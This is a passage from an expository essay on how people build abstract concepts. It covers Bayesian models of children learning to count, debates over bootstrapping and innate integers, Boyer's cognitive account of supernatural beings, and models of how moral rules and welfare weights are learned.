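A two-knower's rule combines the tests with IF. If the set has one member, the answer is "one"; if it has two, the answer is "two"; otherwise there is no answer. The rule for counting in general is about as short:

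If the set has one member, the answer is "one". Otherwise, remove a member, apply this whole rule to what is left, and give the number word that comes after the result.

Suppose there are three ducks. Three is more than one, so the learner removes a duck and applies the rule to the other two. Two is also more than one, so the learner removes another and applies the rule to the last duck, which gives "one". The learner then takes the next word, "two", as the answer for two ducks, and the word after that, "three", as the answer for all three. The same rule works for any number of ducks, as long as the list of words is long enough. None of the basic operations takes a number to its successor, because "next" applies only to words.

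The learner ranks the candidates by the same Bayesian method as in the "wudsy" example, with an extra penalty for recursion. The training examples were artificial, but the number words occurred about as often as in recorded speech around children aged 20 to 40 months, where "one" is by far the most common. The learner ranked the rules for a one-knower, a two-knower and a three-knower highest in turn, and then switched to the counting rule, which ranked well above the others after 200 examples.

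A small example shows why the switch happens. A learner is choosing between a memorised rule that covers only "one", "two" and "three" and the recursive rule. The starting odds and the examples here are invented. The penalty on recursion puts the memorised rule ahead by a million to one at the start. As in the main run of the real model, a speaker gives the correct word 75% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all ten words in the list, so the correct word has a probability of 0.75 + 0.25/10 = 0.775.

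If the learner sees two cats and hears "two", both rules give that word a probability of 0.775, so such examples don't change the odds between them. If the learner sees six cats and hears "six", the recursive rule again gives the word a probability of 0.775. The memorised rule doesn't cover six, so it gives each of the ten words a probability of 0.1. Each correct example with more than three objects therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the recursive rule by 0.775/0.1, or 7.75.

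| Correct examples with more than three objects | Posterior odds (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 for the memorised rule |
| 6 | 4.6 to 1 for the memorised rule |
| 8 | 13 to 1 for the recursive rule |
| 10 | 782 to 1 for the recursive rule |

The learner could extend the memorised rule to "four", "five" and so on, but the rule would get longer with each word, and larger numbers are so rare in speech that the extra length would take a long time to justify. The recursive rule covers them all without getting longer.

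The model explains the order of the stages better than their timing. Piantadosi and colleagues were free to choose the penalty on recursion. Without a penalty, the learner starts counting soon after it learns "one", which children don't do. But the stages appeared in the right order across penalties spanning about 19 orders of magnitude.

A more serious problem is that extra examples of "one", "two" and "three" can't help a three-knower in this model, as the hundred pairs of cats illustrate. Yet *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, by Das, Cheyette and colleagues, describes an experiment published in 2020 which found that practice at counting small sets does help children make the leap. Carey's account predicts this, because more practice gives the child more chances to notice the analogy. Das and colleagues built a model in which the learner searches for such analogies. A three-knower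 can find two of them, because the steps from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three" each add one object. But their prototype chooses among only 75 possible systems of number meanings, far fewer than the 2012 model could construct.

### Whether the account is circular

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that the child's generalisation can't produce the concept of natural number unless the child already has it. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word always means one more. Fran then learns the usual words after "nine", but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan to follow "nine" with "none", "one", "two" and so on. Jan calls ten cookies "none" and eleven cookies "one".

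Jan always follows the rule that the next word means one more, but her system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock. To rule out such a circle, she would have to know that the sequence has a first term that follows no other, that two different terms never have the same next term, and that the sequence contains only the terms reached from the first by repeatedly taking the next. Mathematicians use these axioms to define the natural numbers. A child who knew them would already have the concept of number and would not need to bootstrap it.

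One could reply that any induction leaves alternatives open. Rips and colleagues answer that Jan's difficulty is worse, because "next" has no meaning for her beyond "nine" when she makes the generalisation. She therefore isn't choosing between two known ways to continue.

Piantadosi and colleagues reply that their learner can represent circular systems but rejects them because they take a longer rule and predict the wrong words for larger sets. When they labelled sets in a cycle of five, the same learner acquired the cycle, so its basic operations do not force it to arrive at the natural numbers. Children consider circular systems too. One child told an interviewer that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again at zero. When told of a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but insisted there wasn't.

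This answers only half the objection. The 2012 model takes the list of words as given, and if that list looped back to its start, the counting rule would too. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that a learner who has always found a new word at the next step would expect to keep finding them, but they did not build this into the model. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, accept that the model can learn how "one" to "ten" relate to sets and that it reorganises its procedures roughly as children do, but they deny that this is bootstrapping in Carey's sense.

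Carey herself replies that the list is only one ingredient, and that children also bring logical abilities and recursion to the task. Being able to repeat an operation is not yet having a concept of how many things are in a set, just as a child can keep adding blocks to a tower without knowing how many there are. This answers a possible objection that recursion already contains the natural numbers, since one can apply an operation once, twice, three times and so on without end.

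The objection refutes the idea that one generalisation from three words yields the whole infinite sequence. It is much weaker against the claim that children construct exact meanings for "five" to "ten". Children also reach the two achievements at different times, since they can count out seven fish a year or more before they understand that numbers never end.

### The view that the integers are innate

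Alan Leslie, Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel avoid the circle by denying that children construct the integers. On their view, children are born with a way of counting without words and with a successor function, which takes any number to the next one. Children then have to discover that the counting words match numbers they can already represent.

Infants respond to simple changes in number. The University of Helsinki's *Can a machine ever learn to think abstractly like humans?* describes a test that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Infants saw an adult reach behind a curtain and remove one of two dolls, and they looked for longer than usual when the curtain rose and both dolls were still there. But an infant who was only keeping track of each doll would also be surprised, so infants don't need a successor function to react this way.

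Carey and Barner object that innate integers don't explain why learning takes so long or happens in the stages it does. If a two-year-old can already think of exactly seven, it is odd that she needs more than a year of hearing "seven" before she can use the word. Leslie and colleagues could answer that matching words to numbers correctly is difficult. That is possible, but children often learn other new words quickly.

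Studies of people whose languages lack number words partly support each side. These people have trouble remembering exact quantities of even moderate size, which suggests that counting words do more than label numbers people already have in mind. But they can match large sets exactly, so understanding one-to-one pairing doesn't depend on having the words. Carey and Barner allow that children may have innate knowledge of the integers, but they currently see no evidence for it.

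Even if the successor function were innate, the mind would still compose the concept of seven by starting from one and applying "one more" repeatedly. Carey and the nativists disagree about whether children have to put together "one more" itself.

### Beyond counting

The counting rule doesn't extend to zero. It removes things from a set until one is left, which can never happen if the set starts out empty. Three-year-olds may have trouble with "zero", but Rips and colleagues note that they probably have less trouble with "no", as in "Fred has no cookies". Children may therefore have the idea of absence before they connect it to the numbers.

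Counting seems to contribute something to the idea of infinity. In *Everything is Infinite*, Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues (2023) asked 112 American children aged 4 to 7 for the biggest number they could think of, whether they could add one to it, and whether numbers ever end. They asked similar questions about space and time. Most children gave answers consistent with endlessness in all three cases. Those who understood the rules of counting better were more likely to think that one can always add 1 to a number, but no more likely to think that numbers, space or time go on forever. If children built all their ideas of infinity from counting, we would expect those who understood counting better to be more likely to hold those beliefs too.

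An unending process also differs from an infinite set treated as complete. According to *Symbolic representations of infinity*, people usually grasp endlessness in childhood, but some never form the idea of a complete infinite set, even as adults. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez have proposed instead that such ideas come from metaphors based on bodily experience.

In *Origins of numbers*, Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione (2025) think that people build numbers from a richer set of basic operations than "one more". In their proposal, putting sets together gives addition, and making sets of sets gives multiplication. Someone can then think of 21 as two tens and one without going through every number before it. They point to unschooled Tsimane adults in the Amazon, who sell goods at prices that are often multiples of five pesos. Most could count to 25 or beyond, but they found adding 5 easier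 than adding 1. Practice with prices could explain this as well as a general language of thought could.

Word frequencies provide broader evidence. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, found that books in six languages mention 24 more often than 26, and 36 more often than 34. The words in each pair are equally complex, but 24 and 36 break down into smaller factors. Divisibility by 2 and 3 still mattered when they left out multiples of 5 and 12, so the number of hours in a day can't be the only reason. But their model, which builds every number from 1 by addition and multiplication, didn't predict how common multiples of ten are.

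To define negative numbers, Dehaene and colleagues add one more operation, "the number n such that". A negative number is the n such that n + p = 0, where p is a positive number. A fraction is the n such that n × p = q, and the same operation can define square roots and imaginary numbers. This shows that a few parts are enough to define these numbers, but there is no direct evidence that people learn them by forming such definitions.

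How children learn fractions suggests that definitions are not enough. Das and colleagues describe children who treat fractions as an odd sort of whole number and add the tops and bottoms separately, so that ½ + ⅓ comes out as ⅖, which is less than ½. Das and colleagues say children stop making this mistake when they connect the symbols with amounts that can be divided, such as lengths.

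## How religious ideas and moral rules might be built

People can't check ideas about ghosts or duties the way children check their ideas about number, by counting. Even so, religious ideas from distant societies resemble one another, and children learn moral rules that adults seldom spell out. Some researchers explain both facts by people's general abilities to combine concepts they already have and to infer rules from a few examples.

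### Boyer's recipe for a supernatural being

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, in *Religious thought and behaviour as by-products of brain function* (2003), argues that people make supernatural beings out of concepts they use every day. People sort things into very broad categories, such as persons, animals, plants and artefacts (things that somebody made). Each category brings expectations that nobody needs to state. A person has a solid body, grows old and has beliefs. An artefact is solid too, but it doesn't age as animals do, and it has no thoughts. The recipe has three steps:

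1. Start with one of the broad categories.
2. Break one of its expectations, or give it a property that belongs to another category.
3. Keep all the other expectations.

People can form the concept of a ghost by starting with the concept of a person and dropping the expectation that solid bodies can't pass through walls. Listeners need to be told only that ghosts pass through walls. They infer the rest from what they know about people, who see what happens around them, remember it, form beliefs and act on them. If a ghost was in the room when a man burned his brother's will, listeners expect the ghost to know what he did and perhaps to be angry about it, although nobody told them that ghosts have memories.

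The idea of a statue that hears prayers combines the concept of an artefact with the concept of a mind. Worshippers can assume that the statue understands requests, has wishes of its own and may remember a broken promise. But it is still an artefact in other ways. Somebody carved it, and worshippers don't expect it to grow. It also stays where people put it, so worshippers have to go to it.

Boyer, in *Cognitive Aspects of Religious Ontologies*, counts no more than fifteen combinations of a category and a broken or transferred expectation, even with the rare ones included. Some are much more common than others. A spirit has an ordinary mind and a strange body, while a zombie has an ordinary body and no mind of its own. Spirits appear almost everywhere and zombies don't, probably because a mind allows many more inferences than a body does. People who believe in zombies also believe that someone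 with a normal mind controls the zombies. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect to find a religion with an all-powerful god who perceives nothing.

Gods often have simpler minds than humans in one respect. To predict what a neighbour will do, people have to keep track of what the neighbour has found out. With a god or an ancestor, they can usually just assume that it knows whatever is true.

Boyer's account shows how people could get from a concept of things they can see to a concept of things they can't. They need to change only one thing about the concept of a person to think of a ghost, a person whom nobody can see. This combination is very short, but it allows many inferences because people categorise the ghost as a person. Boyer takes the broad categories as given, and whether children are born with them is a separate question.

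An experiment that Justin Barrett and Frank Keil published in 1996 supports the third step of the recipe. They asked people to describe God, and most said that God can attend to everything at once. The same people then heard short stories about God. When they recalled the stories, they often wrongly remembered that God had dealt with one problem and then turned to another, or had failed to perceive something because an obstacle was in the way. Atheists, Hindus and Christians all made these mistakes. A story has to tell events in some order, which could have encouraged the first mistake, but this doesn't explain the second. People seem to keep using their ordinary expectations about persons even when those expectations contradict their beliefs about God.

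Theologians can build ideas that don't fit the recipe, such as the Christian Trinity, in which three persons are one God. Boyer says such ideas survive because scholars teach them, and that ordinary believers mostly ignore them.

### Whether people remember odd ideas better

The recipe explains how someone could think of a ghost, but not why so many societies have the idea. Boyer argues that people remember such ideas well. A story spread by word of mouth dies out unless listeners can recall it, so even a small advantage in memory adds up over many retellings.

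The earliest evidence suggested instead that supernatural ideas drop out of stories as people retell them. In a study published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had British students retell a Native American story about ghosts, and after several retellings the story no longer included the ghosts. But the story was also foreign to the students, which could explain why they left the ghosts out.

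Boyer and Ramble (2001), in *Cognitive templates for religious concepts*, tried to remove this confusion by inventing material that followed the pattern of religious ideas but came from no religion the participants knew. For example, participants read about exhibits in a museum on another planet, some ordinary and others impossible, and later wrote down as many as they could remember. People in France, Gabon and Nepal recalled the impossible items better than the ordinary ones. In Gabon and Nepal, they also remembered items that broke the expectations of a broad category, such as artefact, better than items that broke only the expectations of a narrower kind of thing.

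Strangeness alone does not seem to explain which ideas people remember. Boyer describes an experiment that tested recall of increasingly odd artefacts. Some disappeared every now and then, some had offspring, and some had offspring of a different species. People recalled the last kind, which breaks two expectations at once, better than ordinary artefacts but less well than the other odd ones. In *Spreading non-natural concepts* (2001), Barrett and Melanie Nyhof had 52 American students pass on a written story. Items that broke the expectations of a category survived the retelling better than items that were merely bizarre.

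Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006), in *Memory and Mystery*, got a more complicated result. They had 94 American students study a list of 18 two-word phrases for five minutes. Some phrases were ordinary, such as "closing door" and "thirsty cat". Others recombined the same words into something impossible, such as "thirsty door" and "closing cat", so the words in the odd phrases were no easier to remember on their own. Each group's list had 0, 5, 9 or 13 odd phrases. The students recalled what they could after a short distraction and again, without warning, a week later.

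In the lists that mixed the two kinds, students at first remembered 54% of the odd phrases and 63% of the ordinary ones. After a week, they remembered 22% and 28%. Yet the group whose list had five odd phrases remembered more of its whole list after a week than the other groups did, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Norenzayan and colleagues concluded that a few odd ideas help people remember the ordinary ones around them. They compared this with the Bible, which mostly describes everyday events, with an occasional miracle.

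They also looked for this pattern in the folktales of the Brothers Grimm. As a rough measure of popularity, they counted the web pages that mentioned each tale. The counts ranged from 34,430 for "Cinderella" to 12 for "The Ditmarsh Tale of Lies". They then compared 21 popular tales with 21 obscure ones of similar length. Two readers who did not know the hypothesis counted the impossible elements in each tale.

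| Impossible elements in the tale | Share of tales that were popular |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 30% |
| 2 to 3 | 76.5% |
| More than 3 | 33% |

The number of merely bizarre elements, such as a house made of gingerbread, made no difference. These results are weaker support than they seem, because Norenzayan and colleagues chose the range of two to three after seeing where the popular tales clustered. A fair test would apply the same range to a new collection of tales. Film studios have also adapted several of the popular tales, for reasons that may have had little to do with how memorable they are.

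Other experiments raise the possibility that any sort of surprise makes an idea easier to remember. In *Memory for expectation-violating concepts*, people remembered phrases such as "illiterate teacher" and "wooden bottle", which are unusual but possible, better than "speaking cat" or "melting teacher". Boyer and Ramble would predict the opposite. Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan (2016), in *Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content*, reused the museum story with 89 students, compared with 18 people in Boyer and Ramble's first experiment. The students recalled an average of 3.3 of the 12 odd exhibits and 2.3 of the 12 ordinary ones. But the odd items lost this advantage when Willard and colleagues put similar content into short folktales. They also found that people who tend to see human traits in animals and machines had a poorer memory for items with misplaced human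 traits, presumably because these surprised them less.

If surprise makes an idea memorable, the effect should fade as the idea becomes familiar, and most believers have known about their gods since early childhood. Memory may therefore help explain how belief in a new god spreads, but it is less likely to explain why people keep believing in an old one. Boyer's account of how people construct the idea of a god doesn't depend on these results.

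### Mickey Mouse and Zeus

Mickey Mouse fits the recipe because he is an animal with a human mind, and he is memorable, but people don't pray to him. Barrett replied in 2008 that a successful god must also break only a few expectations, be an agent, know things that matter to people, act in the world in ways they can detect, and inspire rituals. According to Barrett, Santa Claus meets some of these conditions but not all.

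Gervais and Henrich (2010), in *The Zeus Problem*, respond with the example of Zeus, who meets all five. The ancient Greeks sacrificed animals to him and built him a great temple at Olympia. Students today learn the same stories but don't start to believe in him. Since the idea of Zeus has hardly changed, its content can't explain why almost everyone stopped worshipping him.

Zeus still has some worshippers. Cognition and Culture's *The Zeus problem revisited* (2010) reports that about 2,000 people in Greece follow a revived form of the old religion. It also mentions Jediism, a religion based on the *Star Wars* films. These examples show that an appealing idea can attract some believers without an unbroken tradition, but 2,000 people are a tiny share of a country where nearly everyone belongs to the Orthodox church. In a comment on the article, Olivier Morin doubted that many scholars had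 ever thought content was the whole explanation. Boyer, for example, claims only that content matters when other things are equal.

Gervais and Henrich think that belief depends mostly on who else believes. People tend to adopt the beliefs of the majority and of those they admire, and they look for signs that others mean what they say. Joseph Henrich calls one such sign a credibility-enhancing display, an action that someone would be unlikely to take unless they sincerely held the belief. Eating a mushroom, for example, is a good way to convince others that it isn't poisonous. Martyrdom is the extreme case in religion. The theory also accounts for why children stop believing in Santa Claus as they grow up, even though his description stays the same. Their friends stop believing, and their parents stop leaving out milk and cookies for him.

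Willard and colleagues tested both parts of this argument. In their experiments, odd ideas were consistently harder to believe, even when they were easier to remember. On a seven-point scale, students rated the ordinary museum exhibits 6.6 for believability on average and the odd ones 3.5. The museum was on another planet and so obviously fictional, so the researchers repeated the test with short science news items. The gap was smaller but still clear.

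They then gave each student five one-dollar coins to bet on which news items were true. A correct bet doubled the money. An actor posing as another student argued for either the odd items or the ordinary ones, and either bet on them or bet nothing. When the actor bet on an item, the odds that the student would also bet on it rose nearly sevenfold. When the actor only argued for the items, there was no clear effect. This fits Henrich's theory. But someone who praises a story and then won't risk a free dollar on it looks insincere, so the experiment is a poor test of whether words alone can persuade. Betting a dollar on a news item is also very different from religious faith.

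Whether an idea catches on may also depend on what people already believe. In another comment on the article about Zeus, Jesper Sørensen compared two Indian ideas that reached the West. The Hare Krishna movement had promoted the god Krishna in Europe for almost 40 years with little success, while reincarnation had become popular despite opposition from the main churches. He argued that reincarnation fitted existing ideas about progress and the individual, whereas a convert to Krishna had to replace a whole set of beliefs.

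Inventing a new god shows that a novelist or a group of AI agents can combine concepts, but the idea of a god can't by itself make anyone devoted to it.

### How a learner narrows down a moral rule

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational rules* that people acquire moral rules through general-purpose learning from examples. This agrees with Greene's view that moral thinking uses the same mental mechanisms as other thinking.

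Suppose a child who has just joined a class sees the teacher tell off three pupils. One dropped a wrapper on the floor, one threw a ball of paper and one tipped out some pencil shavings. The child considers two possible rules. The narrow rule is "don't put litter on the floor". Assume that 4 kinds of act break it. The broad rule is "don't let there be litter on the floor". Eight kinds of behaviour break this one, because it also forbids 4 kinds of failure to clear up, such as walking past a wrapper somebody else dropped.

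All three examples break both rules, so a learner who only eliminated rules that didn't fit would be stuck. The size principle settles the matter. If the examples are a random sample of the things that a rule forbids, the likelihood of seeing them is

P(d | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

where d is the set of examples, h is the rule, |h| is the number of kinds of conduct that would break it, and n is the number of examples. If any example doesn't break the rule, the likelihood is zero. For the narrow rule, the likelihood is (1/4)³, or 1/64. For the broad rule, it is (1/8)³, or 1/512. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1.

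Under the broad rule, half of the tellings-off should be for failing to clear up, so the chance of seeing none in three is only 1 in 8. The learner takes the absence of such cases as evidence against the broad rule, much as the "wudsy" learner took three blue examples in a row as evidence against BLUE OR GREEN.

By Bayes' rule, the child should combine this with how plausible each rule seemed beforehand. A child from a very tidy home, who at first thought the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one, would now favour the narrow one by 2 to 1. If the teacher then tells somebody off for walking past a wrapper, the child can reject the narrow rule, unless teachers sometimes make mistakes.

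The principle depends on how the examples reach the learner. Teachers more easily notice a pupil who throws paper than one who fails to pick it up. If that is why the child has seen only cases of throwing, three examples are much weaker evidence for the narrow rule, and a careful learner would have to allow for this.

### "Do not do" or "do not allow"

Many moral rules are narrow in this way. "Don't steal" forbids stealing but doesn't oblige anyone to stop thieves. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and psychologists disagree about why people treat the two differently. Some attribute this to an innate moral grammar, others to emotions. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), propose that people learn the distinction because most violations they hear about are things someone did rather than allowed.

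*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about this research, describes the basic experiment. Participants saw examples in which a person broke an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain result, and then judged new cases. They counted other actions that caused other results of the same kind as breaking the rule, but not failures to prevent such results.

The size principle predicts this conclusion from several examples, but participants drew it from just one. In the litter case, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so participants must have already expected the rule to be narrow. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people acquire it from all the other rules they have learned.

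They call the expectation an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If you have opened several bags of marbles and each held only one colour, and you then draw a red marble from a new bag, you'll conclude that the rest are red too. One marble is enough because you learned from the earlier bags that the marbles in a bag share a colour. In the same way, somebody who knows many "do not do" rules needs just one example to place a new rule among them.

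To test this, Ayars and Nichols first taught participants three made-up rules. Some participants learned only rules about doing something, and others learned only rules about allowing something. All of them then had to work out a new rule, and those who had learned rules about allowing were more likely to think that it also forbade allowing something. Learning three such rules shifted people's expectations more than learning one did.

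So a few minutes of experience can change the expectation, as should be the case if people learned it. But an innate expectation could be adjustable too, and the participants already had experience with rules. The theory also doesn't explain why societies have so many "do not do" rules for children to learn from. One plausible reason is that they are easier to obey. A person can refrain from theft, arson and murder all at once without doing anything, but nobody could prevent every theft, fire and murder in a town.

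Nichols extends the approach to what people may do when no rule applies. If adults teach a child mainly by listing what is forbidden, the child can reasonably infer that they would have mentioned any other prohibition. The child then concludes that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed, a general principle of liberty that no adult ever stated.

### Learning whose welfare counts

Morality includes prohibitions, but it also requires people to decide how much one person's interests matter compared with another's. In *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017), Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modeled how a child could learn this from other people's choices.

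Each person in the model gives a weight to every other person's welfare. In a simplified form, the value of an option to person i is

V = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …

where each W is how well one of the people affected would fare, and each α is the weight that i gives to that person. People usually choose the option with the higher value, but not always. The learner sees the choices and works backwards to the weights.

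Suppose a woman can save either her brother or two strangers, and she saves her brother. To use invented numbers, if she were impartial and gave everyone a weight of 1, saving her brother would be worth 1 and saving the strangers 2. If she gave family a weight of 3, the values would be 3 and 2. A standard formula for imperfect choosers makes the probability of an option proportional to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its value. Under this formula, she has a 27% chance of saving her brother if she is impartial and a 73% chance if she favours family. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds that she favours family by about 2.7, and three independent choices like it would multiply them by about 20.

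The model builds the weights from a few general principles, such as caring about family, about one's own group, about those who have helped one in the past, or about everyone. These principles can produce judgements about an unlimited number of cases, whereas a learner who stored a separate weight for every pair of people would have none for a newcomer. The learner in the model also assumes that members of a group tend to give the principles similar importance. After watching a few families, the learner can make a good guess about what a stranger would do for a brother the learner has never seen.

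Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a second stage, in which the learner has discovered what other people care about and now sets its own weights. It moves towards the values of the people it cares about, and it tries to make its principles consistent with its attachments. For instance, someone whose principles give no weight to outsiders may become close friends with one. They could treat the friend as an exception, or remove the conflict by giving more weight to outsiders in general. In simulations, changes like this could transform the values of a whole society within a few generations.

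The simulations show that such learning is possible, but not that children do it. Weights on welfare also can't represent every moral distinction people make. Pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma has the same result as switching the trolley to a side track with one person on it. If everyone involved is a stranger, the weights lead to the same choice in both cases, but many people would switch the trolley and not push the man. To represent that difference, the learner would need rules about how a death comes about, such as those Nichols studies.

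### Knowing a rule and being bound by it

The new child in the classroom could learn "don't hit" from examples in the same way as the rule about litter. But the two rules differ in authority. If the teacher allowed littering for the day, dropping a wrapper would no longer break a rule, but children generally think hitting would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. A learner can use the size principle to work out how much conduct a rule covers, and the result is the same for both kinds of rule.

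In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols study why people think some moral claims are true for everyone and others only for certain groups. In their experiments, the more widely others accepted a claim, the more inclined participants were to conclude that it held universally. This inference is sensible, because a universal truth should be easier to agree on than a local custom. But it explains only why people believe a rule applies to everyone, and a rule that everyone accepts can still be bad.

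Boyer doubts that people get their moral rules from gods, though many believers would say that a god gives those rules their authority. In most societies, gods and ancestors are what Boyer calls "interested parties" rather than lawgivers. People usually imagine that they know what somebody did and share that person's sense of whether it was wrong. On this view, people already have the moral judgement when they attribute it to an ancestor. Belief in the ancestor could still affect how they behave, since they may think the ancestor is watching when nobody else is.

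Learning a rule also doesn't give the learner a motive to follow it. A con artist, for example, can understand trust without valuing it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had to build the motive into their model by assuming that the learner wants its values to match those of the people it cares about. Without this assumption, the learner could work out a community's values perfectly and remain indifferent to them.

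## Other proposed sources: innate faculties, emotion, the body and culture

In Nichols's account, a learner that starts with concepts such as act, cause and intention can work out a moral rule from a few examples, without needing emotions. Critics of such accounts believe that people also need an innate moral faculty, or emotions. Other researchers trace abstract ideas, including those of mathematics, to the body or to what earlier generations worked out and passed on.

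### Mikhail's moral grammar

People who would turn the trolley onto a side track with one man on it, but would not push the man off the footbridge, often can't explain the difference. One participant in an early experiment by the legal scholar John Mikhail wrote, "Very odd. I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

Mikhail (2017) thinks that people unconsciously analyse such cases as a lawyer would. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, he breaks each case into a series of events and sorts them into means, ends and side effects.

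| | Side track | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throw the switch; turn the trolley | Touch the man (battery); throw him (battery); make the trolley hit him (battery) |
| End | Stop the trolley from killing the five | Stop the trolley from killing the five |
| Side effects | The trolley hits the one man (battery); he dies (homicide) | The man dies (homicide) |

The order of events shows which harms are means. In the side-track case, the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns, before it hits the one man. In the footbridge case, they are safe only after the trolley has hit the man.

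Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, attributes the two verdicts to two rules that people follow unconsciously. One forbids intentional battery. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits an act with a harmful side effect if the harm isn't a means to the good result, the good outweighs the harm, and no better option is available. Turning the trolley satisfies this principle, but pushing the man doesn't.

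Mikhail's account relies on combining concepts as much as Greene's does. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) builds the basic concept of battery from a voluntary act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, and the harmful contact itself. He disagrees with Greene and Nichols about where the rules come from. He argues that children hear too little about such cases to learn the rules by general reasoning, much as Chomsky argued about grammar. On this analogy, a universal moral grammar lets each child build the particular morality of its community. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) also explore the analogy in *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*.

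In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) examined 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. They found the same overall pattern of answers in every country, though the strength of people's preferences varied considerably. An innate grammar would explain the shared pattern, but children everywhere might also learn similar rules from similar experiences.

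Nichols thinks children can learn to distinguish means from side effects, and May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains how the size principle could teach them to do so. A pupil might make a classmate cry as a means of creating a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry as a side effect. The harms that people cause on purpose are a subset of the harms that they foresee. If adults condemn only the deliberate harms in front of the child, then by the size principle the child should favour the narrower rule, which forbids causing that harm on purpose. But the child must already have the concept of doing something on purpose, and Nichols doesn't explain where that concept comes from.

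Signs of moral judgement in babies would support Mikhail's view, because babies have had little time to be taught. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill while one figure pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most of the infants then reached for the helper. But Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and found no such preference (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2025). McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the original idea was wrong, the method was unsuitable or the Covid-19 pandemic affected the results (*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, 2026). *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find a preference, using a scene with a ball and measuring where the babies looked instead of what they reached for.

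The footbridge case raises a problem for Mikhail. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) reprints results from experiments in which a man named Joe could push the victim by hand, push him with a pole, or drop him through a trapdoor by using a switch. People objected more when Joe's own muscles supplied the force, even through a pole. The trolley hitting the victim is a means of saving the five in every version, so that can't explain the difference. Mikhail could answer that pushing adds further batteries. Greene prefers to explain it by general learning, in which a type of action comes to feel bad because it has usually had bad results. This would also explain why people dislike firing a fake gun at someone even when they know it's harmless.

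Brain scans support Greene's view that no part of the brain is dedicated to moral thinking. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined 50 imaging papers and found that dilemmas and simpler moral questions both engaged the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. People also use these areas to judge value and to work out what others are thinking. *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (2024) found that moral decisions engage the brain's network for social thinking, but decisions about risky or ambiguous options don't. That difference is poor evidence for a moral faculty, because a gamble need not involve other people.

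Mikhail can accept all these findings. He follows the vision scientist David Marr in separating what a system computes from the hardware that computes it. One computer chip can run both a chess program and a tax program, and the tax rules are still specific to tax. So the scans can count against a separate moral organ without ruling out rules specific to morality.

If Mikhail is right, general learning from a child's experience would not give a machine human moral judgement. Engineers could write his rules into a program, but the program would still have to work out from an ordinary description who touched whom and why. A language model might not need the built-in rules, because it reads far more about harm and blame than any child hears, including law books that state the principle of double effect outright. May suggests a better test, training a machine under conditions like a child's.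 If it couldn't learn moral rules that way, that would be some evidence against Nichols.

### Emotion

Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually judge by quick, emotional intuition and think of reasons afterwards. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many people condemn them, and still do after an interviewer points out that the story rules out each harm they mention. But in 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues reported that many participants didn't believe the act would be harmless, and so had a reason to condemn it even though the story ruled out harm.

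The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives emotion a larger role. He holds that to think theft is wrong is to be disposed to feel guilty about stealing and angry at thieves. He doesn't think this requires an innate moral faculty, and in *Is Morality Innate?* (2007) he suspects that the idea of such a faculty appeals to people partly because it makes our species look nobler.

Some of the early evidence for these views has not held up. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged others more harshly when something disgusting was nearby, such as a foul smell. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz reported a similar effect from a bitter drink. Eleven laboratories later repeated the drink experiment with more than a thousand people and found no such effect. A 2015 review of the disgust experiments by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found a small average effect that might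 disappear after allowing for unpublished studies that found no effect.

Evidence from brain damage is stronger. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower forehead, helps people use emotions in making decisions. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to both sides of this region. The patients were unusually willing to approve of acts such as pushing the man off the footbridge, but they judged many other moral cases normally. They evidently understood the dilemmas, so they seem to have lost a feeling rather than a concept.

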